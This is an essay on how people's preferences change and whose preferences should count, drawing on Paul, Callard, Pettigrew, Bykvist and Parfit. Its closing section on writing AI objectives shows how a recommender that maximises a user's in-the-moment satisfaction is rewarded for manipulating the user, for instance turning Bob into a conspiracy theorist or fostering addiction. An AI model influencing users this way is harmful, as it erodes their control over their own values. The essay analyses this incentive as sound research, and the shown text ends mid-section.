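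On this argument, one can respect the mother's choice to stay at home and also insist that her daughter be free to study medicine. A grandfather who cites the mother's happiness as a reason to keep the daughter at home is making a mistake, because that judgement holds only after a person's preferences have changed, and the question about the daughter arises before any such change. Likewise, the daughter's opportunities are no reason to tell the mother that she has wasted her life.

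I find the fourth step hardest to apply because it requires comparing two futures in which the woman would have different values. At eighteen, she couldn't have imagined either well.

### Choosing what one can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the usual advice for big decisions fails for some of life's most important choices. That advice is to imagine how each option would turn out and choose the one that seems best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that the experiences Paul has in mind teach people what something is like, which nobody can learn without going through it, and also change their core preferences and life goals. Falling in love for the first time is one example. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds becoming a parent, moving to a new country, going to war and facing a serious illness.

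Each kind of change blocks a different part of the calculation. To calculate the expected value of having a child, a couple needs the probability and the value of each possible outcome. They may be able to get the probabilities from statistics, but if the values depend on what being a parent is like for them, they can't assign those values because they don't yet know what it is like. Even if they could find out, they would have to decide whether to score the outcomes by the preferences they have now or by those they would have as parents. As with Elster's villagers, each set of preferences may favour the life that goes with it.

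Asking parents is of limited help in deciding whether to have children. Most may say they are glad they did, but they are judging by preferences that parenthood gave them, and some may have adapted to a situation they can't leave. Paul suggests that people can choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

Kauppinen is more optimistic, arguing that much of what matters in a life choice, such as friendship, achievement and meaning, isn't a matter of how things feel, so people can weigh it without having had the experience. Someone can know that raising a child would be a valuable relationship without knowing what it feels like. This is a good answer to the problem of the missing values but a weaker one to the problem of changing preferences, because parenthood may also change how much a person cares about achievement compared with relationships.

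Paul's argument also has to allow for easy cases. A shark attack would be transformative, but nobody needs to experience one before deciding not to swim with hungry sharks. *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks* proposes that the difficulty arises only when a choice could satisfy some of a person's new core preferences but frustrate others. Parenthood fits that description, since a new parent may get the closeness they now want but too little rest. If the proposal is right, the problem covers fewer decisions than Paul's definition suggests, though those decisions are still among the most important.

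### Working towards a value

In Paul's examples, a person has one set of values before a decision and another after it. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a slower process, called aspiration, in which people try to acquire a value they only partly understand. Ammann illustrates it with Daniel, who falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects his friend hears something he is missing. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles at first but eventually comes to love the music.

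Callard says Daniel acts on a proleptic reason, which rests on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". He doesn't value jazz yet, so he can't give that as his reason for the effort, but he also isn't just trying to please his friend. He knows his reason is inadequate and expects to understand it better as he goes on. For Callard, this makes the change rational even though Daniel's starting values couldn't fully justify it.

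Aspiration avoids part of Paul's problem because Daniel doesn't have to evaluate the whole outcome in advance. Each concert teaches him a little more, and he can give up if his suspicion begins to look wrong. Some changes can't be made this gradually. A couple can spend years learning to care for other people's children, but at some point they either have a child or they don't. Someone changed by an accident has no chance to aspire to the change beforehand.

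A cult also offers its recruits an inkling of some greater good. Elsa might have gone to her first meeting for much the same reason as Daniel went to his second concert. Callard explains how a change of values can be rational, but an observer also needs to know whether the person still controls that change.

### The power to intervene

Ammann proposes that a change of values is illegitimate to the extent that it damages the person's ability to intervene in it, such as by slowing, stopping or redirecting it. The word "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where people can judge a government by how it came to power, whatever they think of its policies. The test likewise concerns how the change happened, not whether the new values are better. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time. The cult's methods worked by taking that ability away from Elsa, even if she chose to attend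 the first meeting.

The test avoids some of the trouble with endorsement. We don't have to rely on Elsa's present love of jazz or her gratitude to the cult, because we can examine what the cult did to her capacity to object. The test is also less demanding than Colburn's, since a hidden influence matters only to the extent that it makes the person less able to steer.

Some worthwhile changes, however, offer no chance to stop halfway. One objection compares them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it's dangerous to pause. If a person wants to cross, and would still want to with more knowledge and reflection, the lack of a stopping point hardly seems to make crossing wrong. Ammann takes this objection seriously but is wary of relying on what an imagined, wiser version of the person would accept, since there might be several such versions and nobody knows what they would say. Ammann accepts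 that the test will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good. That may be reasonable when a powerful outsider causes the change, though the test seems too strict for parenthood, which people can't undo but can consider for years beforehand and keep shaping afterwards. The test is more plausible if it lets people knowingly give up some control and condemns influences that weaken their control without their agreement.

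A friend talks Alice into caring less about her diet. The change is legitimate if she can argue back, ask her doctor and stop listening, even if she ends up agreeing with everything the friend says. She may be unable to forget a good argument, but she keeps control in the relevant sense because she can still look for a reply. The change is not legitimate if the friend lies to her, wears her down when she is exhausted, or cuts her off from anyone who disagrees. Persuasiveness alone should not disqualify a change, because a test that ruled it out would reject changes people make because someone gave them a good reason.

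Someone tries an addictive gambling app out of curiosity and within a year wants to play every night. They chose to start, so a test that looked only at how the preference began would find nothing wrong. But the app gradually weakens their ability to stop, and that counts against the new preference whether they regret it, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, or insist that the evenings are well spent. How much it counts depends on how much control they have lost. A coffee drinker who could quit with a few days of headaches has lost very little, and it would be absurd to discount their liking for coffee. App makers who hide the button for closing an account do more damage to users' control, and some of it is deliberate.

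**A disability to which someone has adjusted.** A woman loses her sight at thirty and at forty says her life is good and she wouldn't give up much to see again. A test of content would probably discount her preference, because it treats blindness as a deprivation. Ammann's test requires looking at the accident and the adjustment separately. She had no control over losing her sight, but she may have had a great deal of control over how she adjusted, such as by learning Braille, changing careers, and finding friends who didn't treat her as an invalid. If so, her preference has as much authority as anyone's. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* supports looking at how each person adjusted, because it finds that what psychologists call adaptation covers many processes, including coping strategies and help from other people, and that it can work for good or bad.

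Suppose instead that she has spent the ten years in an institution that decides when she eats and whom she sees, and she says the same thing. Her contentment may still be genuine, but the institution has left her little power to influence what she came to want. The right response is to give her back some of that power, through training, company and a choice of where to live, and then ask her again. If she gives the same answer, it deserves more weight than before. Her answer doesn't show in either version that the accident was a good thing to happen to her at thirty, or that anyone should stop trying to prevent similar accidents.

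## When earlier and later preferences disagree, which should count?

A person can change slowly, with good information and full control, and still end up wanting the opposite of what they once wanted. Neither set of preferences is then suspect, and anyone acting for that person's whole life needs a way to choose between them. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) starts from such a case, Pettigrew's own decision about whether to adopt a child, which had already taken more than ten years. Pettigrew valued time with friends above being a parent, but had seen some of those friends reverse that order when their first child arrived.

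A person whose earlier and later preferences disagree can aim to live prudently, which Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes as always acting so as to coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires as well as possible. When those desires can't be coordinated, the person can follow the present ones, give the past ones some weight, weigh all of them together, or look for something more basic that never changed.

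### Only what the person wants now

The best argument for counting only present preferences is that they already include any concern a person has for other times. If Pettigrew cares about the happiness of a future self who is a parent, that care is a present desire and counts along with the rest. If Pettigrew doesn't care, it's hard to see why there would be a reason to defer to that future self.

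In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) challenges people who care only about their own interests. They may ask why they should care about desires that are not theirs. Someone could equally ask why they should care today about desires they do not have today, and anyone who takes the first question seriously will have trouble dismissing the second.

Pettigrew replies that the argument conflates how much a person now values something, such as conformity, with how much weight their values in ten years should get in today's decisions. The argument would succeed if utilities only summarized a person's choices, because those choices would already reflect any weight given to past or future values. But Pettigrew takes utilities to measure real attitudes, and on that view a person can know exactly what they value today and still wonder how far to act on it.

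Acting on present preferences can also go badly by the person's own standards. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who, at one o'clock, would most like to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer to stay off it, and would least like to spend half an hour there. Once they log on, they will want the full half-hour, and by 1.31 they will again rank it last. If they do what they most want at each moment, they log on, stay for half an hour, and get the outcome they ranked last both before and afterwards.

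Predicting the lapse helps a little. The person can stay offline, which gets them their second choice, or install an app that cuts them off after five minutes, which gets them their first choice minus the cost of the app. A bolder remedy is to make a plan at one o'clock and stick to it regardless of what they want at five past. Pettigrew objects that, under this rule, someone who once made a plan for their whole life could never rationally act on a new preference. Sticking to the plan seems right for half an hour online because we already side with the person's preference at one o'clock, but it seems much less right when the change in preference will last.

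### The poet and the Russian

Parfit asks whether a desire that someone no longer has can still give him a reason to act. He considers a man who, when young, wanted most of all to be a poet, and whose desire was not conditional on its lasting. The man now has no wish to write poems. If desires counted by their strength and duration, he might still have a strong reason to write some, since he may have wanted to be a poet for longer than he has wanted anything since. That is hard to believe, and Parfit holds that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about.

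Parfit's thesis seems to imply that it doesn't matter what happens after our deaths to the things we wanted, since the dead no longer care about anything. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper argues that this inference relies on an ambiguity and that Parfit need not accept the conclusion, but also has doubts about Parfit's case for the thesis.

Some past desires still seem to count. In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist, 2022), a writer finishes her life's work and falls into a coma just before it is sent off to be published. She no longer wants anything, but publication still seems to make her life a better one. Another character has a miserable childhood, wishes for a fulfilling future, and gets it. The wish doesn't make the childhood any less bad, but getting the life one always wanted should count for something. Bykvist concludes that people's attitudes to other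 times in their lives affect how good the life is as a whole, though not how good it is at any particular time.

But nobody in these two cases has changed their mind. The writer in the coma has no new preference for the old one to override, and the adult likes the life the child wished for. The cases show that a past desire can count when nothing later opposes it, but the poet's old desire would have to count even though something does. The University of Oxford talk *Past Desires and Well-being* goes further, arguing that anyone who equates well-being with getting what one wants must deny that fulfilling past desires adds to it.

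Parfit's other well-known case does involve a change of mind. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing.

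If he does ask, in middle age, many people feel that she should refuse. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the other person from it, but the middle-aged man can't release her if he is not, in the sense that matters, the person she made the promise to. However, this defence of the wife undermines what her husband did, because if the older man is somebody else, the young one signed away somebody else's inheritance. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) also finds the case more complex than Parfit allows, and suggests that life might be much harder if people thought of themselves this way.

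Gratitude is a more modest reason to count past preferences. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew suggests that people may have to take their past selves' values into account if those selves made sacrifices to put them where they are. Suppose a woman lived cheaply for ten years to save for a year of writing, and would now rather buy a boat. She has the money only because her earlier self went without in order to write, so perhaps she should at least write for the summer. This would explain why the poet has no obligation to act on his old desire, if he never gave anything up for it. But it is a strange sort of debt, because a creditor can normally cancel what is owed, and here the creditor is the same woman who now wants the boat.

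### How a life feels to the person leading it

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist discusses a choice in which present preferences are an especially poor guide. Someone considering marriage knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and prefer being married if they don't. Bykvist thinks we should consider how a person feels about a life while they are leading it, and ignore how they would have felt about a life they never led.

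In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) works this out with grids of numbers. A positive number means the person favours a life, a negative number means they are against it, and zero means they are neutral. One of the grids fits the marriage case.

| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to unmarried life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the person marries | −2 | 0 |
| If the person stays unmarried | 8 | 6 |

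In each row, the person prefers the life they don't have. Bykvist compares only how the person rates each life while living it, −2 for marriage and 6 for staying single, and concludes that staying single is better for them. The 8 is the rating the person gives, while single, to a marriage they would dislike once in it.

This method can overrule a preference that the person would hold whichever life they led. Suppose they would rate the first of two lives 0 and the second −2 if they led the first, but 8 and 6 if they led the second. Either way, they would prefer the first life. Bykvist still picks the second, because the person would be glad of it while leading it (6), but would be indifferent to the first while leading that one (0).

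That looks high-handed, but a rule of always following such agreed preferences can lead in a circle. Suppose a person could lead one of three lives, A, B and C. Leading A, they would rank the lives C, A, B, from best to worst. Leading B, they would rank them A, B, C, and leading C, they would rank them B, C, A. They would then prefer A to B whether they led A or B, B to C whether they led B or C, and C to A whether they led C or A. The rule therefore makes A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

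Bykvist later applied the same idea to the periods of a single life, so that how good a period is for someone depends on their attitude to it at the time. Moreno (2025) argues in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* that this leaves out too much. In Moreno's example, a young person rates their adventurous youth 10 and their quiet old age −5. When they are old, they rate their youth −3 and their old age 7. Bykvist's method counts only the 10 and the 7. But if the young person minds that they will end up living quietly, the −5 reflects a real dissatisfaction, and Moreno sees no good reason to exclude it from how well off they are when young.

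Moreno thinks there are two separate questions here. To find how well off the person is in a period, we add up all the attitudes they have during it, which gives 5 for youth and 4 for old age. To find how good a period is for them, we add up all their attitudes towards it, from whatever time, which gives 7 and 2. Both methods give a total of 9 for the whole life. Bykvist's two numbers come to 17, because they omit 8 points of disapproval between the young person and the old one. (Bykvist would count that disapproval when judging the life as a whole, so the dispute is only about single periods.)

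Moreno suggests that Bykvist's method seems so natural because many attitudes to other times aren't really about those times. If I love grapes and know that I will dislike them when I'm old, I don't mind whether I get any at eighty. My love of grapes only means that I would enjoy some now. We can safely set such preferences aside in favor of the older person's. But someone who wants to be honest at eighty, even if by then they no longer care about honesty, has a preference about that time, and it conflicts with what they will want then.

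### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to count everything. A person is a collective of selves with different values at different times, and whichever self is in a position to decide does so on behalf of all of them. The value of an outcome o is

U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

where u₁(o) is the utility that the first self assigns to the outcome, w₁ is the weight on that self, and the weights add up to 1. If the outcomes are uncertain, the person then calculates expected utility in the usual way, using the probabilities they believe in now.

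Here is the adoption decision with invented scores, leaving out past selves for simplicity.

| | Score now | Score later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt | 4 | 9 |
| Don't adopt | 7 | 5 |

Let w be the present self's weight, so that the later self has the remaining 1 − w. The totals are

adopt: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

don't adopt: 7w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 2w

Adoption has the higher total when 9 − 5w is greater than 5 + 2w. This is true when w, the present self's weight, is below 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, adoption has the higher total, 6.5 to 6. If the present self has 60% of the weight, adoption has the lower total, 6 to 6.2.

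The two later scores belong, in a sense, to different people. The 9 is the score a parent would give to being a parent, and this parent will exist only if the adoption goes ahead. The 5 is the score the person would give to being child-free after staying child-free. The parent might give the child-free life a 2, but Pettigrew leaves that score out because, for each outcome, he counts only the future selves who would exist if the person chose it.

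If w is 1, only present preferences count, and the person doesn't adopt. If w is 0, the comparison is between 9 and 5, which is how Bykvist would compare the two later lives. If w is between 0 and 1, it can be rational to adopt a child without currently wanting to. Pettigrew compares this to a voter who supports a policy against their own narrow interests because they give some weight to everyone else's.

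### Scales and weights

The threshold of 4/7 assumes that a point means the same to every self. Pettigrew compares utilities to temperatures, which we can give in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A person's utilities still describe the same wants if we double them all and add a constant. Rescaling is harmless within one self, but it can change the answer when we weigh different selves against each other. If we double both later scores, to 18 and 10, adoption wins whenever the present self has less than 8/11 (about 73%) of the weight.

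Even adding a constant to one self's scores can change the threshold in this case. The parent's score counts only towards adoption, so adding 10 to it raises only that option's total and moves the threshold to 14/17, or about 82%. If a single later self had scored both options, adding 10 to that self's scores would raise both totals equally and leave the threshold unchanged. The method therefore needs a common zero for all the selves as well as a common unit.

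Bykvist reasonably sets the zero at the point where a person is neither for a life nor against it. The unit is harder to set. Bykvist points out that people compare the strength of attitudes all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Pettigrew spends a chapter on formal ways to make such comparisons. One of them, the zero-one rule, gives each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. This is easy to apply, but it treats someone with mild wants as though they cared as much as someone with passionate ones.

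Setting the weights may be the bigger difficulty. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) illustrates this with Fernando, one of Pettigrew's characters, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He would like to sign, but he knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's theory of rationality requires only that Fernando's weights add up to 1, so he could justify either choice by picking suitable weights. Burri objects that this gives him no practical guidance.

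Pettigrew does say more about which weights are reasonable, if not rationally required. Borrowing Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness, Pettigrew gives more weight to selves who resemble the present one. This favours signing and could also change the adoption decision. Suppose the present and later selves get equal weight if the person stays child-free, but the later self gets only 40% if the person adopts, because a parent is less like the present self. Adoption's total then falls from 6.5 to 6, and its lead disappears.

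Burri then introduces Fernanda, who has the same values as Fernando in the opposite order. She wants portraits now and will want to give to charity when she retires. The rule of resemblance implies that she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say that her later values deserve more weight because they are morally better. Parfit's Russian example can be reversed in the same way. If a young reactionary made his wife promise never to let him give his land to the peasants, and he later wanted to give it to them, far fewer people would want her to keep her word. Much of the sympathy for the original promise must therefore come from approval of the young man's ideals, not from any authority that earlier preferences have over later ones.

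Pettigrew's theory allows better values to get extra weight, but Burri takes this as a sign of how little the theory settles. If values get their weight from being good, someone has to judge which values are good, and an account based on the person's own wants was supposed to avoid that. Burri still recommends Pettigrew's book to people looking for guidance because, in Burri's view, no work in decision theory can do much better.

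The weights can also change over time. If each self gives itself the most weight, Fernando might pay a fee today to set up a donation that he can cancel, then pay another when he retires to cancel it. He would still have the portraits but would have paid two fees, even though he learned nothing unexpected in between. Pettigrew denies that being open to this kind of loss makes a person irrational, but an adviser who managed someone's affairs this way would still cost them money.

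### Can a sum respect a reason to live?

A weighted sum treats a categorical desire as one more score. Suppose a composer lives for the opera he is writing. Someone offers him a comfortable post abroad, which he knows will gradually leave him contented and indifferent to music. He now scores composing 10 and the post 0. Later, he would score composing 6 if he had stayed with it, because it is hard, or the post 9 if he had taken it. If his present scores have weight w and his later scores have the rest, the totals are 6 + 4w for composing and 9 − 9w for the post, so the post wins if w is below 3/13, or about 23%. If weight went by years lived, and he had forty years left, this year's scores would get about 2%.

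For Williams, a future is worth wanting only if it offers some hope for the aims the person has now. From the composer's present point of view, those forty contented years would come after he had lost his reasons for wanting them. The formula can't account for this, because it assumes that he already has reason to care about his later selves and determines only how much.

Weighting by resemblance protects him mainly against sudden changes. If the contented man were so unlike him as to get only 10% of the weight, the post's total would be 0.9, and the opera would easily win. But if he moves abroad one year at a time, and cares slightly less about music each time, he may never face a choice between his present self and someone very different. He could lose the opera through a series of decisions that each passed the test.

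Giving categorical desires a veto would protect the opera completely, but it would also protect too much. A sixteen-year-old who lives for her band could rule out every later life in which she cared about something else. The weighted sum also works better for someone in a passing depression. He may have no categorical desire today, in which case a veto would not protect him, but the weighted sum would still count the preferences he will have next spring, when he is glad to be alive.

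A sensible compromise is to protect the projects a person names, such as a writer's unfinished novel, for as long as those projects remain central to their life. We would still have to decide whether the earlier or later self gets to name them, but that question would come up less often than if we had to weigh earlier preferences against later ones for every decision.

### Is there something underneath that never changes?

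All these methods would be unnecessary if a person's values only seemed to change. Suppose that on Monday you offer to bring me ice cream on Friday. I would rather have lemon sorbet now, but on Fridays I always prefer dark chocolate, so I should ask for the chocolate. According to what Pettigrew calls the unchanging utility solution, which resembles work by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, my values are the same on both days. I value the pleasure of eating, and only the flavour that gives me that pleasure changes. Similarly, someone who likes rollercoasters at twenty and will prefer steam trains at ninety may want physical enjoyment throughout.

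Pettigrew accepts this analysis for such cases, and tells a story about a brother who hated broccoli. When Pettigrew said he might learn to like it, the brother asked why he would want to, since he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. His mistake was to judge the broccoli he would eat later by his present taste, when at both times he wants to enjoy his food.

It's harder to find something a person values throughout when their basic values change. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than making her own decisions, and knows that police work would make her value it much more. Most plausibly, what she might value throughout is being in situations she approves of at the time. On this account, she should rate each moment of a possible career by how far it gives her what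 she wants at that moment, and add up the ratings.

The first problem with this method is that it overemphasizes getting what one wants in the moment. Chinara, another of Pettigrew's characters, longs to have written a novel. She sees no value in a half-written one, and other writers have told her that the longing fades once the book is done. If she writes it, there will be no moment at which she has what she then wants, so the method gives her no reason to write it. But nobody would call her irrational for starting. If each of her selves scored her whole life instead of a single moment, all the selves working on the novel would favour a life that includes the finished novel. Pettigrew does not object to that version, because it is a weighted sum with equal weights.

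The method also makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Suppose conservation would suit Aneri's present values to a degree of 6, and police work would suit the values she would acquire as a police officer to a degree of 6.1. The method would then require her to join the police, however much it changed her. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to hold a value if one were ready to swap it for any other that was slightly easier to satisfy.

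A different version of the view concerns final values, the things people want for their own sake. On this version, final values are the ones we would never want to lose, and any value that changes must have been a means to something else. If someone thinks their opinions about how to organise society ought to develop, those opinions were never final. The final value is a higher one, about how such opinions should develop.

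This claim is appealing because people often discover that what they took for a goal was only a means. But if any value that changes counts as never having been final, the claim is true by definition and can't help anyone predict which of their present values will last. Wanting to keep a value doesn't guarantee keeping it, either. The Russian regarded his ideals as essential to him, and took precautions because he expected them to fade.

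People can also want their final values to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness for its own sake but would like to care slightly less about it and slightly more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does. Giang's wish about his own values might be called his constant value, but such wishes often change too. Someone who is glad to be child-free may prefer not to become a person who wants children, but may be glad of the change after adopting a child.

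### What people would want on reflection

Perhaps the stable values are the ones people would reach with full information and sound reasoning. The economist John Harsanyi took these to be people's true preferences. This view explains many ordinary corrections. For example, if Alice orders a salad because she wrongly believes it is healthier than the soup, then in a clear sense she wants the soup.

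Bykvist doubts that idealising preferences removes conflicts between them over time. What someone would care about if fully informed still depends on their psychology, which changes. A bachelor who wants to marry only if he would go on liking it might well stop wanting to if he learned that he would hate being married. But if he believes that marriage is sacred, learning this would give him no reason to change his mind. He and the disillusioned husband he would become could know all the same facts and still disagree.

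A philosopher could guarantee agreement by defining ideal preferences as those of someone who cares about exactly the right things to the right extent. But Bykvist points out that the person's own attitudes would then play no part in the answer, because we would first need to know what the right things were.

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. As quoted in the essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, the idea is that an AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, find the desires that converge, and derive its goals from those. Combining many people's wishes raises its own problems, but the proposal also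 has to work for one person.

The essay calls the definition vague and expresses doubt that anyone can currently tell whether the process converges or has only one possible end point. It adds that Yudkowsky apparently considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was published, though no replacement has been widely accepted.

Whether reflection settles down is a separate question from whether it always ends up in the same place, since a process can settle down in different places. As a toy model, suppose a number between 0 and 1 represents how much someone cares about art compared with helping others, and each round of reflection changes it by a fixed rule.

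| What each round of reflection does | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves the person halfway to 0.7 | Settles at 0.7 | Settles at 0.7 |
| Moves the person halfway to whichever extreme is nearer | Settles at 0 | Settles at 1 |
| Moves the person halfway to 1, then next time halfway to 0 | Swings between about 0.67 and 0.33 | Swings between about 0.67 and 0.33 |

Only the first rule gives what the proposal needs. It describes the correction of factual mistakes fairly well, since good evidence should lead everyone towards the same answer. Someone who judges each new argument by the ideals they already have is roughly following the second rule. Their views eventually settle, but where they settle depends on where they began. Under the third rule, the starting point soon stops mattering, but the person's views never settle. Vivid experiences might affect someone this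 way, such as a year in a conservatory followed by a year in a field hospital, if each made the one before seem less important.

Under the third rule, the order of the rounds also matters. A person who starts at 0.5 and has one round of each kind ends at 0.375 if the round that favours art comes first, and at 0.625 if it comes second. If a designer had to stop the reflection at some point, their choice of schedule would determine the person's values.

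Nobody knows which rule is closest to how people reflect. To find out, one would have to take the same person through the same considerations twice, in different orders, without their remembering the first time. Most people probably follow different rules on different subjects. The starting point is also likely to matter in Yudkowsky's version, because it refers to the people we wish we were, and that wish changes over a lifetime. The young Russian wishes to be a steadfast socialist, while the landowner of fifty may wish to be a man who provides for his children. An AI that extrapolated from each of them would correct towards different ideals from the start.

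The usual answer is to act only where the different extrapolations agree. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* suggests how much agreement to expect, although it discusses the moral intuitions that humans share rather than one person's wants. Those intuitions give clear answers to some questions, such as whether an AI should kill everyone, but they rank possible outcomes only partially, and a great many utility functions fit them equally well. Something similar may be true of one person over time. An AI would probably find that Alice doesn't want anyone to lie to her about her health whether it extrapolated from her preferences in January or in June, but it might get different answers about the burger.

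## Can an AI's objective be written for a person whose preferences change?

Whichever preferences ought to count, an AI system can act on them only if someone writes them as an objective, a quantity for the system to maximise. Carroll and colleagues, who told the story of Alice and the fast food, compared eight ways of doing this. Each either rewards the system for changing people in ways they may not want or is so restrictive that the system can do nothing in many settings.

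### A reward function that can move

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task done step by step. A Markov decision process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The system chooses actions by a rule called a policy, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The horizon is the number of steps the system plans for.

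In the standard version, the reward function never changes. In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, there is a different reward function for each state of mind the person might be in. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, each written θ
- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
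- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person, when in state of mind θ, gives to that step

The fourth part lets an action change the person as well as the world. The fifth lets two versions of a person score the same step differently, even if one of those versions isn't present when the step happens. For example, someone can have a view today about how a system should treat them if they ever lost their mental capacity.

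Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if applied to that person now. This function will therefore reflect other parts of the person's state of mind as well as preferences, such as moods, hunger and false beliefs, and some of what counts as a change of preference in their model is really learning or noise. They accept this because they doubt that any method can separate these things reliably.

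A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. In that case, someone has to choose a rule, U, that gives each possible history one overall score.

Treating the person's state of mind as one more fact about the world and using a single reward function doesn't avoid the choice. Someone must still decide whose view scores each step, and the obvious answer (the view the person has at the time) is one of the eight objectives below. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has chosen U, the problem turns back into an ordinary Markov decision process, provided that each state includes the history so far. The standard mathematics therefore works for changing preferences, but it doesn't determine which U to use.

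### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

At each step, a system can either show its user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. By his original preferences, each showing scores −100 and each step of doing nothing scores 10. By a conspiracy theorist's preferences, each showing scores 100 and each step of doing nothing scores −100. The table gives the totals over five steps.

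| Who scores the five steps | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob with his original preferences | −500 | 50 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 500 | −500 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 300 | 50 |

The first two rows disagree about which policy is best, so the case is normatively ambiguous. The third row is what a system would earn if it maximised Bob's satisfaction as he goes along. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Always showing conspiracies loses 100 on the first step, while Bob still has his original preferences, and gains 100 on each later step:

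−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

With two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and influencing Bob scores 0. With three, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and the gap keeps growing as steps are added. The system converts Bob to believing in conspiracies only because he gives higher scores once converted.

To say that the system influenced Bob, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths that their state of mind could take. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, because it doesn't require the system to aim at changing anyone. It also includes welcome influence, such as a tutoring program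 that leads a child to enjoy algebra.

### Why patience makes influence pay

Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but a theorem shows that the same thing happens much more generally. It covers finite processes in which nothing is left to chance and the person has just two possible states of mind, the original θ₀ and an influenced θ₁. The system can reach a situation where a certain action moves the person to θ₁, and there is no way back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average score per step under policy π, starting from world state s and state of mind θ, when the person scores each step as they are at the time:

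r̄(π, s, θ) = limit, as h grows, of (total score over h steps) / h

Let s₀ be the starting state and s₁ the state just after the influence. Theorem 1 says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive number ε, where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person, then maximising these scores creates an incentive to influence whenever the horizon is long enough.

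If the influenced person can be more satisfied on average than the original person could ever be, a system with a long enough planning horizon will influence them. This is because getting the person to θ₁ takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. The gain afterwards is more than ε per step on average, so it eventually outweighs that loss.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system stops. But if his conversion were permanent, the averages would be 100 and 10, and the condition would easily hold. The theorem also explains why adjusting the numbers helps little. If the original Bob scored a showing at −1,000, the total score with influence would overtake the total without it at the thirteenth step instead of the third. His horror counts only once under this objective, because the conspiracy theorist he becomes scores every step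 after the first.

If conversion is really so bad for Bob, the original Bob's score for it should arguably get worse as the horizon gets longer, but Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If the original Bob may change his scores to make sure he wins, the conspiracy theorist he would become may do the same, and the scores grow without limit.

The theorem shows that this objective favours influence whether or not the person would have agreed to it. It doesn't show that the influence is bad, since a music teacher whose pupils come to enjoy their evenings more than ever before meets the same condition.

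### Why impatience doesn't solve the problem

If planning further ahead makes influence more rewarding, the obvious remedy is to make the system plan only a few steps ahead, which does remove some kinds of influence. A system that plans two steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps to carry out, and it will pass up influence that takes more than two steps to produce a net gain.

But a short horizon also leaves out the long-term downsides of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but leaves people disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead will recommend it, while one that looks further ahead can account for the later losses. That was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a system that plans far enough ahead to give up clickbait may also discover how to get its users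 addicted.

Even a single kind of influence can become worthwhile and later stop being so. In one constructed example, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 | Do nothing |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 | Influence |
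| 15 steps | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 | Do nothing |

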